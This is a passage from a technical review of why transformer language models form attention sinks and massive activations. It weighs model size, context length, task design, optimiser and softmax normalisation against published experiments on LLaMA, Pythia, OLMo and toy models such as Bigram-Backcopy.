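The case for size is stronger if there is a reason for larger models to form sinks, and *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) proposes one. Each attention layer further mixes information from different tokens. With enough layers or a long enough text, the tokens' vectors could become so similar that the model can no longer distinguish them. The paper calls this over-mixing and argues that sinks limit it.

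Over-mixing can take two forms. In rank collapse, mixing over many layers brings every vector in the last layer close to the average of them all. In representational collapse, the vectors of the last two tokens become nearly identical as the context grows longer. Rank collapse is the stronger condition, because vectors that are all close to their average must also be close to each other.

To measure mixing, Barbero and colleagues ask how much a small change to the token at position i can alter the final vector at position j. For a model with L layers, they derive an upper limit:

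sensitivity of j to i ≤ C^L × (sum, over all paths from i to j, of the product of the weights along the path)

C is the largest factor by which any layer can magnify a small change. A path is a route through the layers, such as from position 2 to position 40 in the first layer and from 40 to 100 in the second. Each step's weight is the attention from the later position to the earlier one, summed over all heads, plus a small extra term when the path stays at the same position.

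The number of paths grows quickly with the number of layers. Between positions 2 and 100 there are 99 paths through two layers and 4,950 through three. More heads also raise the limit, because their weights add up. A sink at position 1 lowers the limit, because position 1 cannot attend to position 2, so attention to the sink carries no information about a change at position 2. If there is one head per layer and it gives the sink 0.9 of its attention, only 0.1 remains for ordinary tokens, and the product of the weights along a path with three moves between ordinary positions is at most 0.001.

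Barbero and colleagues therefore predict stronger sinks in models that are larger or that train on longer contexts. The prediction is reasonable, but the inequality doesn't prove it, because an upper limit can rise while the actual sensitivity stays the same. The inequality also treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token would change them. Barbero and colleagues also note that rank collapse really occurs only in linear systems, and a transformer with MLP layers is nonlinear.

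They also tested the idea on Gemma 7B by changing one word of a text, for example "greatest" to "best", and measuring how much the other tokens' vectors changed. Leaving out the BOS token, which also removed the sink, made these vectors change much more. As addition problems got longer, the vectors also stayed further from their average with BOS than without it.

The paper's own training runs include a small model that always had BOS in first place during training. When the token was removed, the sink score fell from 90.84% to 0.05%, but the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, so the model had more or less stopped working. Removing BOS may have damaged Gemma in a similar way, in which case the extra mixing could be a symptom of general damage and not the specific result of losing the sink.

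Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, examine the argument without removing any tokens. They consider a single attention step ranging from no mixing, where each token attends only to itself, to uniform mixing, where it attends equally to every token it can see. They calculate how the average similarity between tokens changes along that range. More mixing does not always make tokens more similar, because the value and output matrices can push vectors apart and, together with the residual connection, can outweigh the averaging.

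A transformer could in principle, then, mix heavily and still keep its tokens distinct, but this seems to be rare in practice. Súkeník and colleagues found that in most heads of LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, GPT2-XL and Mistral-7B, the tokens became more similar as attention became more uniform. This supports the premise of Barbero and colleagues in real models.

Over-mixing gives large models a reason to limit attention between ordinary tokens, but it doesn't explain why they do so with sinks. A head in which every token attends only to itself also avoids mixing, and Súkeník and colleagues find that such diagonal patterns are common in trained transformers. They argue that sinks are more common still because a sink usually takes smaller weights to represent than a diagonal pattern does, and training normally penalizes large weights.

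### Sinks by model size and by context length

The best comparison by size uses models from one family. Barbero and colleagues measured the three LLaMA 3.1 models on 170 prompts, assuming that Meta trained them in much the same way. They counted a head only if it gave BOS more than 0.8 of its attention on average, so their scores can't be compared with those of Gu and colleagues, who used a threshold of 0.3.

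| Model | Layers | Heads in total | Heads with a strong sink (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 45.97 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.49 |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.29 |

This is what the over-mixing argument predicts, and it is the strongest evidence that sinks grow with size. But the numbers would also fit a simpler explanation. The 8B and 70B models each have about 17 heads per layer without a strong sink, and the 405B model has about 28, while the total number of heads per layer rises from 32 to 64 to 128. Perhaps only a limited number of heads in each layer are useful for a given text, and larger models have more sinks because they have more spare heads, whether or not they risk over-mixing.

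Gu and colleagues found less of a trend across five families. They report that larger models tended to have more obvious sinks only in Pythia, a set of models from the research group EleutherAI. An appendix to the same paper says that sinks increase with size within each family, which is hard to reconcile with the main text or with the slight drop from LLaMA2-7B to LLaMA2-13B. The threshold probably explains part of the disagreement with Barbero and colleagues. When 92% or 99% of heads already pass a threshold of 0.3, a larger model can hardly score higher, but a threshold of 0.8 leaves much more room for an increase. Size could therefore make sinks stronger even in models where nearly every head already has one.

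Gu and colleagues also found sinks in the smallest Pythia model, which has 14 million parameters, far fewer than anything usually called a large language model. This seriously weakens any claim that sinks appear only above some size. If there is a minimum size, it lies within or below the range of models that researchers train on ordinary text for study.

Context length is easier to isolate than size. Barbero and colleagues trained several LLaMA-style models of about 120 million parameters with different context lengths. Each model saw 5 billion tokens in total, with the same number in each training step. Models trained with a context of 128 tokens formed essentially no sinks. Those trained with longer contexts formed many, until the effect levelled off. All the models reached similar losses, so the ones without sinks predicted text about as well as the others.

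In a related result, Gu and colleagues found that their 60-million-parameter model developed a sink when each token could attend to a large enough window of recent tokens, but not when the window was short.

These results favour the over-mixing argument over the simplest version of the idea that heads need somewhere to put unwanted attention. If value vectors largely cancel when averaged, a head that spreads its attention evenly would add less to the residual stream in a long context, and so would have less need for a sink. The experiments show the opposite, but this is not decisive because the cancellation may be incomplete.

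The context-length experiment also weakens the case that parameter count makes the difference. Lengthening the context took models from almost no sinks to many without adding parameters. Toy transformers usually read short sequences, so one without a sink may lack it because of its short context rather than its small number of parameters.

Another comparison shows that parameter count alone is a poor guide to how many heads have sinks. In another set of runs, Barbero and colleagues trained a 120-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens, with a context of 2,048 and no BOS. With the threshold of 0.3, they found a sink in 65.15% of heads. That is well above the 45.11% that Gu and colleagues report for a model eight times as large, even though Barbero and colleagues tested on longer texts, which tends to lower the score. Gu and colleagues also moved the score of their 60-million-parameter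 model between about 3% and 74% by changing the learning rate or fixing the first token.

### Massive activations in the Pythia models

The case that size makes the difference is stronger for massive activations. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) studied nine Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints, or saved copies, of each model from its 143,000 training steps, so researchers can track how the activations develop. At each checkpoint they tested, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues divided the largest activation in each layer's output by the median and averaged this ratio over ten texts.

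At the end of training, the highest ratio was 83 in the 14-million-parameter model, 2,350 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 3,200 in the 12-billion-parameter model. Most of the growth occurred between 14 million and 1.4 billion parameters, where a hundredfold increase in size multiplied the ratio by about 28. A further increase of almost ninefold multiplied it by only 1.4. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues describe a steep rise up to 1 billion parameters, a plateau, and a second rise above 6 billion.

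How small a model can be and still have massive activations depends on the definition. In the 14-million-parameter model, the largest value stands out clearly at layer 3, but it is well below 100 and far less than 1,000 times the median, so the model has no massive activations by the usual criterion. Of the three models with exact figures, the smallest whose largest value is more than 1,000 times the median has 1.4 billion parameters. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues argue that the criterion is a poor fit for small models, because the largest values in these models also stay in particular dimensions and persist from text to text. They therefore relax it and track the largest activation in every model.

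The relaxed definition makes it possible to compare models of different sizes, but it groups together ratios that have different consequences, such as 83 and 3,200. Suppose a vector has 512 entries, all of magnitude 1 except for one of 83. Its root mean square is about 3.8, so normalisation shrinks the ordinary entries to about a quarter of their size. If the large entry were 3,200 instead, the root mean square would be about 141. The ordinary entries would shrink to less than a hundredth of their size, and the normalised vector would be close to a constant, which is not true of the first vector.

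No Pythia model has massive activations before training. Once training begins, they follow one of two courses. In the first few layers and the last one or two, the ratio climbs quickly, peaks and then declines. In the middle layers, it rises ever more slowly and is still rising when training ends. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues fit both courses with one formula, in which t is the training step:

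f(t) = A·e^(−λx)·log(x) + K, where x = γt + t₀

The logarithm makes the ratio climb, the exponential lowers it again, and the ratio eventually settles at K. A sets the height of the curve, while γ and t₀ stretch and shift it in time. The curve keeps climbing throughout training if λ is close to zero, but for larger λ it peaks where λ·x·log(x) = 1.

The formula fits very well. R², the share of the variation it accounts for, averages 0.984 over all 188 layers of the nine models and is lowest in the smallest model, at 0.93. But a formula with five adjustable numbers per layer can fit many smooth curves, and Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues chose this one after trying several others. They have no theory that would explain it, so it describes how massive activations grow in Pythia but does little to explain why.

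Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues also tried to predict the five numbers from a model's design. Their predictions were accurate for K, with an R² of about 0.85 on held-out layers, but not for γ, with an R² of about 0.06. The most useful predictor of K was the number of attention heads relative to the width of the residual stream, and K tended to be larger when this ratio was smaller. A model's shape may therefore matter as well as its size, but the two are hard to separate here because width, depth and the number of heads often grow together in Pythia, and all 188 layers come from only nine models.

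The trend in Pythia does not hold across all model families. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in LLaMA-3.2-1B, and setting them to zero raised the model's perplexity on WikiText from 9.07 to 6,249. OLMo-2-7B, which is about seven times as large, has no massive activations.

### The dispute over 6.7 billion parameters

The best-known claim that large values appear suddenly at a certain size is about outlier features, the dimensions of the residual stream that are large at many tokens. The claim came from work on quantisation. To save memory, engineers often store a model's numbers as 8-bit integers, which allow about 250 possible values. If one number in a vector is very large, the scale has to stretch to include it, and many of the small numbers round to zero. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers et al., 2022) found that simple 8-bit methods broke down as models grew. One such method raised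 the perplexity of a 13-billion-parameter model from 12.45 to 19.08, which made it worse than a quantised model half its size.

"LLM.int8()" traced the failure of earlier 8-bit quantization methods in large models to outlier features. Between models of 6 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outlier features rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions affected rose from 35% to 75%. The 6.7-billion-parameter model had about 150,000 outlier values in a text of 2,048 tokens, all in six dimensions. Removing the outlier dimensions increased perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while removing seven random dimensions increased it by 0.1%.

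The two models differ in more than size, so this large jump over a small difference in size may not be a threshold. The 6-billion-parameter model is EleutherAI's GPT-J, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model comes from Meta, which used different training software. Dettmers and colleagues also plotted the same data against perplexity, which falls as models get better at predicting text. In that plot the jump disappeared, and the number of outlier features rose smoothly and consistently as perplexity fell. The number did not always rise with size. Dettmers and colleagues conclude that size is only one of many factors.

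Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, went further and argued that the outliers come from choices made in training. They kept the architecture fixed, varied one setting at a time in models with 6 billion parameters, and measured how much accuracy each model lost when quantized. Accuracy fell by 0.09% with a weight decay of 0.1, which penalizes large weights relatively strongly, and by 1.36% with a weight decay of 0.001. More dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, increased this loss of accuracy, and limiting the size of each gradient reduced it. Models trained in fp16, a 16-bit format with a narrow range, lost more accuracy than those trained in bf16, which has a wider range.

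They then used the best settings to train models of up to 52 billion parameters. They report that quantising the largest had effects ranging from a 0.26% loss in performance to a 0.08% gain, depending on the comparison. OPT-66B, a Meta model of similar size, lost about 42% in earlier tests by Dettmers and colleagues. A model far larger than 6.7 billion parameters can therefore still be easy to quantise.

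This refutes the idea that size alone causes the failure, though it doesn't show that size is irrelevant. Ahmadian and colleagues started with 410-million-parameter models and moved to 6 billion because the smaller ones lost very little accuracy. They also did not train a 52-billion-parameter model with the worst settings. Their results suggest that a larger model is more vulnerable to poor settings, and that good settings can protect it.

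Their evidence about the outliers is also less direct than their conclusion suggests. None of their variants had a dimension that met the threshold of 6 in the definition by Dettmers and colleagues, and adjusted versions of the definition did not clearly track which models lost accuracy. They therefore relied on other signs, such as the rounding error of the activations, which was 6.9 times as large with fp16 as with bf16. The later paper *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) nevertheless supports their general view, reporting that changes to a model's design and training can reduce outlier features compared with standard practice.

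Both sides studied outlier features and the damage from quantisation, so the dispute applies to massive activations only by analogy. An apparent size threshold for massive activations may likewise come from comparing models that differ in other ways. The dispute gives no reason to expect massive activations to begin at 6.7 billion parameters, and they clearly occur in smaller models.

### What size alone explains

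Large size is neither necessary nor sufficient for attention sinks. A language model with 14 million parameters has them, while a model with 1 billion parameters and sigmoid attention has almost none. Within a family of softmax models, such as LLaMA 3.1, size does seem to make sinks stronger. This may be because deeper models need to limit the mixing of information between tokens more, or because they have more idle attention heads, but the existing measurements are not enough to determine which.

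For massive activations, size explains more. The Pythia results give good reason to expect that the largest activations in a very small model will fall short of the usual criterion, even if the model does something similar on a smaller scale. A largest activation of 40 in a toy transformer is therefore not surprising. To find out whether the toy model behaves like a large one, a researcher should check the ratio of its largest activation to the median and whether the same dimensions stand out on every text. Depth may also matter separately from the number of parameters, because a layer has to produce the large value before a later layer can use it.

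No comparison so far has varied size while holding the architecture, data, context length and amount of training per parameter constant. Until someone makes one, a missing sink in a toy model is weak evidence that the model is too small. The cause could also be a short context or a task on which no head ever needs to be idle.

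## The view that task and training make the difference

A one-layer transformer with a single attention head can form a strong attention sink if its task leaves the head idle at some positions. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, built such a task and knew exactly which positions needed the head. If their account is right, many toy transformers lack sinks far more because of their task and training than because of their small size.

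### The Bigram-Backcopy task

Guo and colleagues call their task Bigram-Backcopy. Its vocabulary has 64 tokens, each a single character, and every sequence starts with a BOS token. After most tokens, the next token is drawn at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current token. Guo and colleagues estimated these bigram probabilities from a small collection of Shakespeare's text. The three most frequent characters, "t", "e" and the space, are triggers. After a trigger, the next token is a copy of the one before the trigger, so "h" followed by "e" is always followed by another "h".

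The MLP layer can apply the bigram rule alone, because that rule uses only the current token. The copying rule uses the previous token, which only the attention head can fetch. At the 61 ordinary tokens, the head's output isn't needed and can only disturb the MLP's prediction.

Guo and colleagues trained the model for 10,000 steps, each on 512 new sequences of 256 tokens, and it became nearly as accurate as the task allows. At triggers, the head attends mostly to the previous token. At ordinary tokens, it attends mostly to BOS, which has the smallest value vector in the sequence. Guo and colleagues call this small value vector a value-state drain, and they describe the head as active where it adds a lot to the residual stream and dormant where it adds almost nothing.

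Guo and colleagues removed the head and the MLP in turn, because an attention pattern alone would not prove that the two divide the work this way. Without the MLP layer, the model's bigram predictions fell almost to chance, while its copying stayed much better than chance. Without the attention head, its copying became worse than chance and its bigram predictions did not change.

On some sequences, ordinary tokens attend to triggers instead of BOS. This makes sense because triggers, like BOS, can have small value vectors. Two triggers are adjacent only if a sequence begins with one, so the head almost never has to copy a trigger. A sink in this task needs a harmless value vector, and BOS is just the most convenient token to have one.

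### Why the sink keeps growing

The model gets close to its best possible loss within the first 1,000 steps, but attention to BOS keeps rising long after that and the BOS value vector keeps shrinking. To explain this, Guo and colleagues simplify the model. They assume that the MLP has already learned the bigram probabilities and that the value vector of each ordinary token raises only that token's own logit. They also remove layer normalisation and run the attention head and the MLP in parallel.

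At an ordinary token v, the simplified model's output is

output = log p_v + [e^α / (e^α + M)] · β + Σ_k [M_k·ξ_k / (e^α + M)] · e_k

The first term is the correct answer from the MLP, and the other two come from the head. α is token v's logit for BOS (all its other logits are 0), and β is the value vector of BOS. M is the number of tokens so far, including triggers but not BOS, and M_k of them are token k. ξ_k is the strength of token k's value vector (zero for triggers), and e_k is a vector with 1 in position k and 0 elsewhere.

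Suppose 100 tokens have followed BOS, 10 of which are "a", and the head has a strength of 10. The strength has to be large because at a trigger the head must be able to override every other prediction. If α and β are both 0, the head adds 100/101, or about 0.99, to the logit of "a", which multiplies the odds of "a" by about 2.7 for no good reason. If α is 10 instead, the head adds only 0.0045.

The disturbance therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−α). Once it is small, the extra loss it causes is proportional to its square, e^(−2α), and so is the gradient that pushes α up. Guo and colleagues prove that, with β held at a harmless constant, this gives

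α(t) = ½ log t + a remainder that stays bounded

where t is the training time. The sink logit never stops growing, but the growth becomes very slow. Each further increase of 1 requires about 7.4 times as much training in total.

They then hold α fixed and let β train. The value vector of BOS approaches

β* = [average of the initial β + e^(−α) · average of M_k·ξ_k] · **1** − e^(−α) · (M₁ξ₁, M₂ξ₂, …)

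where **1** is a vector of ones. The first part adds the same amount to every logit, which does not change the prediction. The second part disappears as α grows. What remains is a constant vector, and if β starts with random entries, this vector is shorter than the initial one by a factor of about √64, or 8.

The two results form a loop, which Guo and colleagues call mutual reinforcement. When BOS has a small, harmless value vector, attending to it is a good way to silence the head, so α rises. When α is large, the head writes the BOS value vector at almost full strength at every ordinary token, so training removes anything in that vector that affects the predictions. The loop requires a head that is useful at some positions, because if a head were never useful, training could shrink all its value vectors and it would need no sink.

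The proof covers each half of the loop with the other half frozen. For joint training, Guo and colleagues show only that certain solutions are stable, and some of these have no strong sink. A stable solution can have any α, even 0, if the BOS value vector exactly cancels the sum of the others. They report that trained models end up with a large α, but the theory does not explain why.

The likely reason is that the theory treats the counts M_k as the same at every position. In real sequences the counts vary, but the BOS value vector is fixed because BOS attends only to itself, so it can cancel only one set of counts. At any other position, the error left in the logit of token k is its strength times the difference in counts, divided by e^α + M, so only a large α makes the error small everywhere.

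The full one-layer model partly matches the theory. Its sink logit, measured relative to the other logits, rises roughly with the logarithm of training time between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. It then rises faster and levels off at around 100,000 steps, which the formula doesn't predict. The theory assumes plain gradient descent in very small steps, while the model was trained with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter.

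The value vector also need not be small. When Guo and colleagues trained the simplified model with a learnable MLP, the BOS value vector settled at a noticeable constant unless they added another learnable matrix. The MLP can presumably learn to subtract this constant. When the value vector is not small, the sink provides an implicit attention bias, as Sun and colleagues described in large models, and the head still produces some output.

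### Concentration without an idle head

Training may also concentrate attention on one token even when this doesn't help with the task. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, study a model with a single output, V·softmax(a), and train both the value vectors V and the scores a to bring that output closer to a fixed target. The model could reach the target with equal weights on all tokens or with all the weight on one.

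They prove that with the logistic loss, a common loss for classification, all the attention weight ends up on the token whose value vector was best aligned with the target at the start. A token's score rises if its value vector is better aligned with the target than the current weighted average is. The higher score gives its value vector larger updates, which widens the gap. The process is slow because the total push grows only with the logarithm of training time. With squared error, the total push is finite, so attention usually concentrates only partly.

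Varre and colleagues also trained classifiers on sequences in which every token on its own revealed the correct class. Any spread of attention would have worked for a one-layer softmax model with one head, yet changing a single token often flipped its answer. This happened less often with more heads and layers, because different heads concentrated on different tokens.

This is an alternative explanation for concentrated attention, but it doesn't fully explain sinks. In the logistic case, the winning token's value vector keeps growing in the direction of the target, whereas a typical sink's value vector is unusually small. The proof also doesn't explain why the first token should win. To get a sink, Varre and colleagues assume that the same token starts ahead at every position.

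Their experiment with a two-layer transformer fits both accounts. The inputs were random tokens followed by a pair that the model could complete by finding an earlier copy. With softmax attention, heads in the second layer formed sinks, defined here as giving the first token more than 90% of their attention at the random positions. Copying doesn't help at those positions, so the heads were idle there as well.

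### Massive activations need more depth and Adam

The one-layer model has an attention sink but no massive activations. Guo and colleagues looked for massive activations by comparing the norm of the BOS token's residual-stream vector with the norms of other tokens' vectors, and they call a large difference a residual-state peak. They did not check whether individual entries met the usual threshold of 100, so a peak in a toy model could be too small to count as a massive activation by that standard.

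Models with three or more layers had a peak on Bigram-Backcopy, but models with one or two layers did not. The smallest model with a clear peak has two full layers and an extra MLP, so the third layer doesn't need attention. To find out what the peak does, Guo and colleagues removed the output of the first layer in this model. The peak disappeared, and both the attention on BOS and its value vector returned to normal in the next attention layer. But the test removes everything the first layer computes, so it can't isolate the effect of the large values.

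Depth is one aspect of size, so this result partly supports the other view. But the threshold is only two or three layers, in a model far smaller than any useful language model. It also applies only to massive activations, because one layer is enough for a sink.

The optimiser matters too. When Guo and colleagues trained the three-layer model with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead of Adam, the sinks remained but the peak did not form. With Adam, the length of the BOS vector grew linearly throughout training.

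Their explanation, which they offer as a possible mechanism, starts with layer normalisation. Making the BOS vector longer in the direction that attracts attention helps a little, because the other directions then matter less after normalisation. The benefit quickly becomes tiny. If m is the length in that direction and t the training time, the gradient on m is at most of the order of

log t / (√t · m³)

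SGD's steps are proportional to the gradient, so m almost stops growing. By this formula, m would grow only slightly faster than the eighth root of t, and training ten times as long would increase it by less than half. Adam divides each gradient by the typical size of recent gradients. If a gradient keeps the same sign and changes slowly, Adam's steps stay about the same size even when the gradient is tiny. In a simulation with this formula, m grew linearly under Adam after a short delay and stayed small under SGD.

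Replacing softmax attention with ReLU attention removed both phenomena. In the one-layer model, the loss reached its best possible value after about 200 steps, but the logit of BOS did not rise and its value vector did not shrink. In the three-layer model, no peak formed. A head with ReLU attention can output zero without a sink, so the loop never starts.

In Llama 3.1-8B, attention sinks also appear separately from massive activations. Guo and colleagues found that many heads in the first layer already attend mostly to BOS, before any MLP layer could have produced a massive activation. In one of these heads, every token's query is nearly orthogonal to every key except that of BOS, and the value vector of BOS is close to zero. The massive activation comes from the first two MLP layers, and removing either one eliminates it.

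### Predictions tested in large models

If sinks mark dormant heads, some heads in a large model should have a sink on one kind of text and not on another. Guo and colleagues found that head 25 of layer 16 in Llama 2-7B (counting both from 0) is a clear case. It attends mostly to sink tokens on Wikipedia text, but to other tokens on code from GitHub. When they set its output to zero, the model's loss rose substantially on code and hardly changed on Wikipedia.

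The second result is more important because it shows that the head contributes little where it has a sink, which the attention pattern alone could not show. But Guo and colleagues chose this head because its behaviour was easy to interpret, and two others in the same layer are less clear-cut. Head 28 is more often dormant on code and more often active on Wikipedia, while head 20 switches between the two states with no obvious connection to the kind of text.

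This is compatible with Gu and colleagues' finding that the kind of text barely affects the percentage of heads with a sink, because that percentage can stay stable while many heads gain or lose one. Llama 2-7B has 1,024 heads, so one head changing state moves the percentage by only 0.1 points, and heads 25 and 28 would roughly offset each other.

The active-dormant account also fits the idea that larger models have more sinks because they have more spare heads. Size would then affect the number of sinks through how often each head is active, though this is an inference, not a measured result.

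Guo and colleagues also compared the toy model's training with that of OLMo-7B, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. They examined layer 24 over about 449,000 steps, mainly on the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." The first token and the first period together soon received 90% to 100% of the attention, averaged over heads. Their value vectors shrank between 10,000 and 100,000 steps, and the first token's vector in the residual stream grew linearly, as in the three-layer toy model. Shorter tests on 128 Wikipedia extracts gave similar results.

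The sink logit also rose between 10,000 and 100,000 steps, and the curve looks roughly logarithmic, but Guo and colleagues mark this prediction as inconclusive for large models. The theory also predicts that all ordinary tokens end up giving BOS the same logit, and this prediction held up better. When they added each of 128 random tokens to the end of the text, the logits these tokens gave to the two sinks varied far less than those they gave to other tokens.

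The toy model and the large model no longer match when there is no BOS token. OLMo-7B's first token still becomes a sink without one, even when the words are in random order. The one-layer toy model trained without BOS has no sink at the first token, and triggers and delimiters seem to take over that role. Something about the first position therefore matters more in OLMo than in the toy model. The account does not explain this difference, and a search for sinks in toy models should cover more than position 1.

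The mix of training data may help determine which tokens become sinks. Llama 2 and OLMo use both the first token and the first delimiter as sinks, while Llama 3.1 uses only BOS in ordinary prose. Guo and colleagues suggest that this is because Llama 3.1 was trained on far more code, where delimiters carry real meaning. They estimate that it trained on about 2.6 trillion tokens of code, compared with at most 0.16 trillion for Llama 2 and 0.41 trillion for OLMo. This explanation follows naturally from the view that a sink must be a token the model can do without, but it can't be confirmed from three models that differ in many other ways.

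### How training conditions change the sink

A language model may have many idle heads and still lack sinks if its training is too short or too gentle. Gu and colleagues tested this with their 60-million-parameter model, changing one condition at a time. The standard run lasted 20,000 steps of about 1 million tokens each, or roughly four passes through the 5 billion tokens of training text. A sink first appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 steps and strengthened for the rest of training, by the end of which 18.18% of heads had one.

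Gu and colleagues then reduced the amount of text but kept the number of steps the same. With only 50 or 100 million tokens, fewer than 1% of heads had a sink at any point in training. The model also began to overfit, getting worse on new text while still improving on its training text. They conclude that the lack of data, not overfitting, prevented the sink. That is hard to establish from these runs, because overfitting began between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, just when the sink would otherwise have appeared. This problem doesn't arise in Guo and colleagues' toy model, which was trained on new sequences at every step.

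The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also had a large effect. Among models trained for 20,000 steps, lowering the rate from 0.0008 to 0.0001 reduced the share of heads with a sink from 32.23% to 2.90%. Slower learning could explain part of this drop, so Gu and colleagues also trained the models with lower learning rates for longer, keeping the product of learning rate and steps the same.

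| Learning rate | Steps | Heads with a sink (%) | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 10,000 | 23.44 | 3.79 |
| 0.0004 | 20,000 | 18.18 | 3.73 |
| 0.0002 | 40,000 | 16.81 | 3.68 |
| 0.0001 | 80,000 | 6.29 | 3.67 |

The model with the fewest sinks has the lowest loss, so a model of this size doesn't need many sinks to predict text well. The theory of Guo and colleagues doesn't predict the trend either, because in plain gradient descent the product of learning rate and steps corresponds to training time, and that product is the same in all four rows.

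Weight decay, which penalises large weights, strengthens sinks up to a point. The share of heads with a sink was 15.20% without weight decay and 41.08% with a weight decay of 0.5. At 5.0 it fell to 0.01%, but that model had learned very little, with a loss of 5.24 instead of 3.72. The initial increase fits the argument of Súkeník and colleagues that a sink needs smaller weights than other ways of keeping a head inactive. Since sinks also formed without weight decay, the penalty is not their original cause.

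The length of the attention window also matters. Gu and colleagues found that no sink forms when each token can attend only a short distance back. When the window is long enough for a sink to form, the sink is on the first token of the whole text. Tokens too late in the text to attend to it do not use the oldest token in their own window instead. A token therefore seems to need a stable role to become a sink, not just the earliest position in the window.

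The experiments on the first few tokens support the same conclusion. Gu and colleagues replaced particular tokens in every training sequence, either with random tokens or with one fixed token.

| Change to every training sequence | Where the sink forms | Heads with a sink there (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | First token | 18.18 |
| Random first token | First token | 27.03 |
| Random second token | First token | 20.99 |
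| Random first and second tokens | Second token | 14.08 |
| Same token always first | First token | 74.11 |
| Same token always second | Second token | 69.03 |
| Same token always third | Third token | 69.64 |

A random first token carries no information about the text, so heads lose little by using it as a sink. A fixed token works much better as a sink, and the sink moves to it from position 1, where the share of heads with a sink drops to zero. It is less clear why the sink moves to the second token when the first two are both random. With more random tokens, the sink tends to disappear.

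The training objective can also move the sink. In one run, the model had to predict only the tokens after the first five, and the sink formed on one of those five, but not always on the first.

Several other changes made little difference. Changing the batch size had almost no effect, and sinks still formed when the model had no information about position. With one head per layer instead of eight, 19.50% of heads had a sink, so having few heads is unlikely to explain why a toy model has no sink.

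### Which toy set-ups should lack sinks

The table below shows what these results suggest about some common toy models, assuming softmax attention. The rows are inferences from the experiments above, except for the Bigram-Backcopy rows, which come from tests of that set-up.

| Toy set-up | Attention sink | Massive activations |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, scored only on the answer | Unlikely | Unlikely in one or two layers |
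| Classification, scored only at the last position | Concentrated attention, but on no fixed token | Unlikely in one or two layers |
| Copying from earlier random tokens, with BOS | Likely | Only with enough layers and MLPs |
| Attention-only model trained on text | Likely if training is long enough | Unlikely at any depth |
| Bigram-Backcopy, one or two layers, Adam | Yes (tested with one layer) | No (tested) |
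| Bigram-Backcopy, three layers, SGD | Yes (tested) | No (tested) |

Modular addition is the clearest case in which the task should prevent a sink. The model reads two numbers and an equals sign, and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by a fixed number. The training loss counts only the prediction at the equals sign. The model needs any useful head there on every input, and what the head writes at other positions has no direct effect on the loss. Training can shrink all the value vectors of a spare head, because that head never has to become active.

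The training data for such a task are also limited. With numbers from 0 to 99, there are only 10,000 possible questions, and models often see the same ones thousands of times. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, sinks were absent when the training data were repeated in this way, but their models learned from text, so the effect may not carry over to this task.

The usual measure of a sink would mislead on such short sequences. Over three tokens, even a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.61, about twice the threshold of 0.3. A better test is whether the last position gives the first token much more than a third of its attention, and whether the first token's value vector is unusually small.

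Copying tasks should produce the opposite result. If the tokens are random and some later recur, a copying head has nothing to copy until the first repetition. Varre and colleagues found sinks in two layers on a similar task. The same model trained without BOS may form only a weak sink, or one on a delimiter or some other token that the head rarely has to copy.

Attention-only models should still form sinks but not massive activations, because MLP layers seem to create these activations in the large models examined so far and in the toy models of Guo and colleagues. The absence of massive activations from an attention-only model is therefore weak evidence about the model's size, even if it has many layers.

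Researchers could miss a sink in any of these set-ups by stopping training too early. They often end a toy run once the loss stops improving, but on Bigram-Backcopy the attention on BOS kept growing for tens of thousands of steps after that point. Models saved at step 500 and step 50,000 could have nearly the same loss but quite different attention patterns.

A simple experiment could distinguish the two views. It would keep the architecture and optimiser of a small model trained on modular addition, but add a BOS token and many scored positions where the correct prediction depends only on the current token. If sinks appear, the original task was responsible for their absence. If none appear even after long training on plenty of new data, the explanation based on idle heads would be doubtful.

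## Whether softmax normalisation is the cause

Softmax weights must add up to one, so an idle head does the least harm by attending to a token with a small value vector. If this constraint causes attention sinks, a model without it should not form them, even if it has the same size and training data and its heads are often idle.

Softmax's requirement that attention weights sum to one is not enough on its own to produce a sink. Barbero and colleagues' models with a context of 128 tokens used softmax and formed essentially no sinks, and a head that always has useful tokens to attend to does not need one. The question is whether heads that sometimes need to contribute nothing would still form sinks under a different attention formula.

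### A task that one softmax layer can solve only with a sink

Ran-Milo answers this by proof for the task introduced earlier, in which a head must output the mean of the tokens so far at a trigger and zero everywhere else. Each token is a vector with at least five entries. The first entry is 1 only for BOS, the second is 1 only for the trigger, and the third is 1 for every other token. The remaining entries are random numbers, except in BOS, where they are zero. For a trigger at position j, the mean includes the trigger itself but not BOS:

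y(j) = (x₂ + x₃ + … + xⱼ) / (j − 1)

The model is a single attention head with no MLP, residual connection or normalisation layer. Its error is the largest distance between output and target across all positions and possible inputs.

By the theorem, any sufficiently accurate softmax model must have a sink. For any small ε and δ, there is an error level η such that every softmax model with error at most η puts at least 1 − ε of its attention on BOS at every non-trigger position, for at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs. This holds however the weights were obtained, regardless of the optimiser or length of training. The proof shows that a suitable η exists but doesn't give its value.

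The argument starts at position 1, where BOS can attend only to itself. The correct output there is zero, so the value vector of BOS, once multiplied by the output matrix, can have a length of at most η. In this task, the value-state drain therefore follows from the causal mask and the required output.

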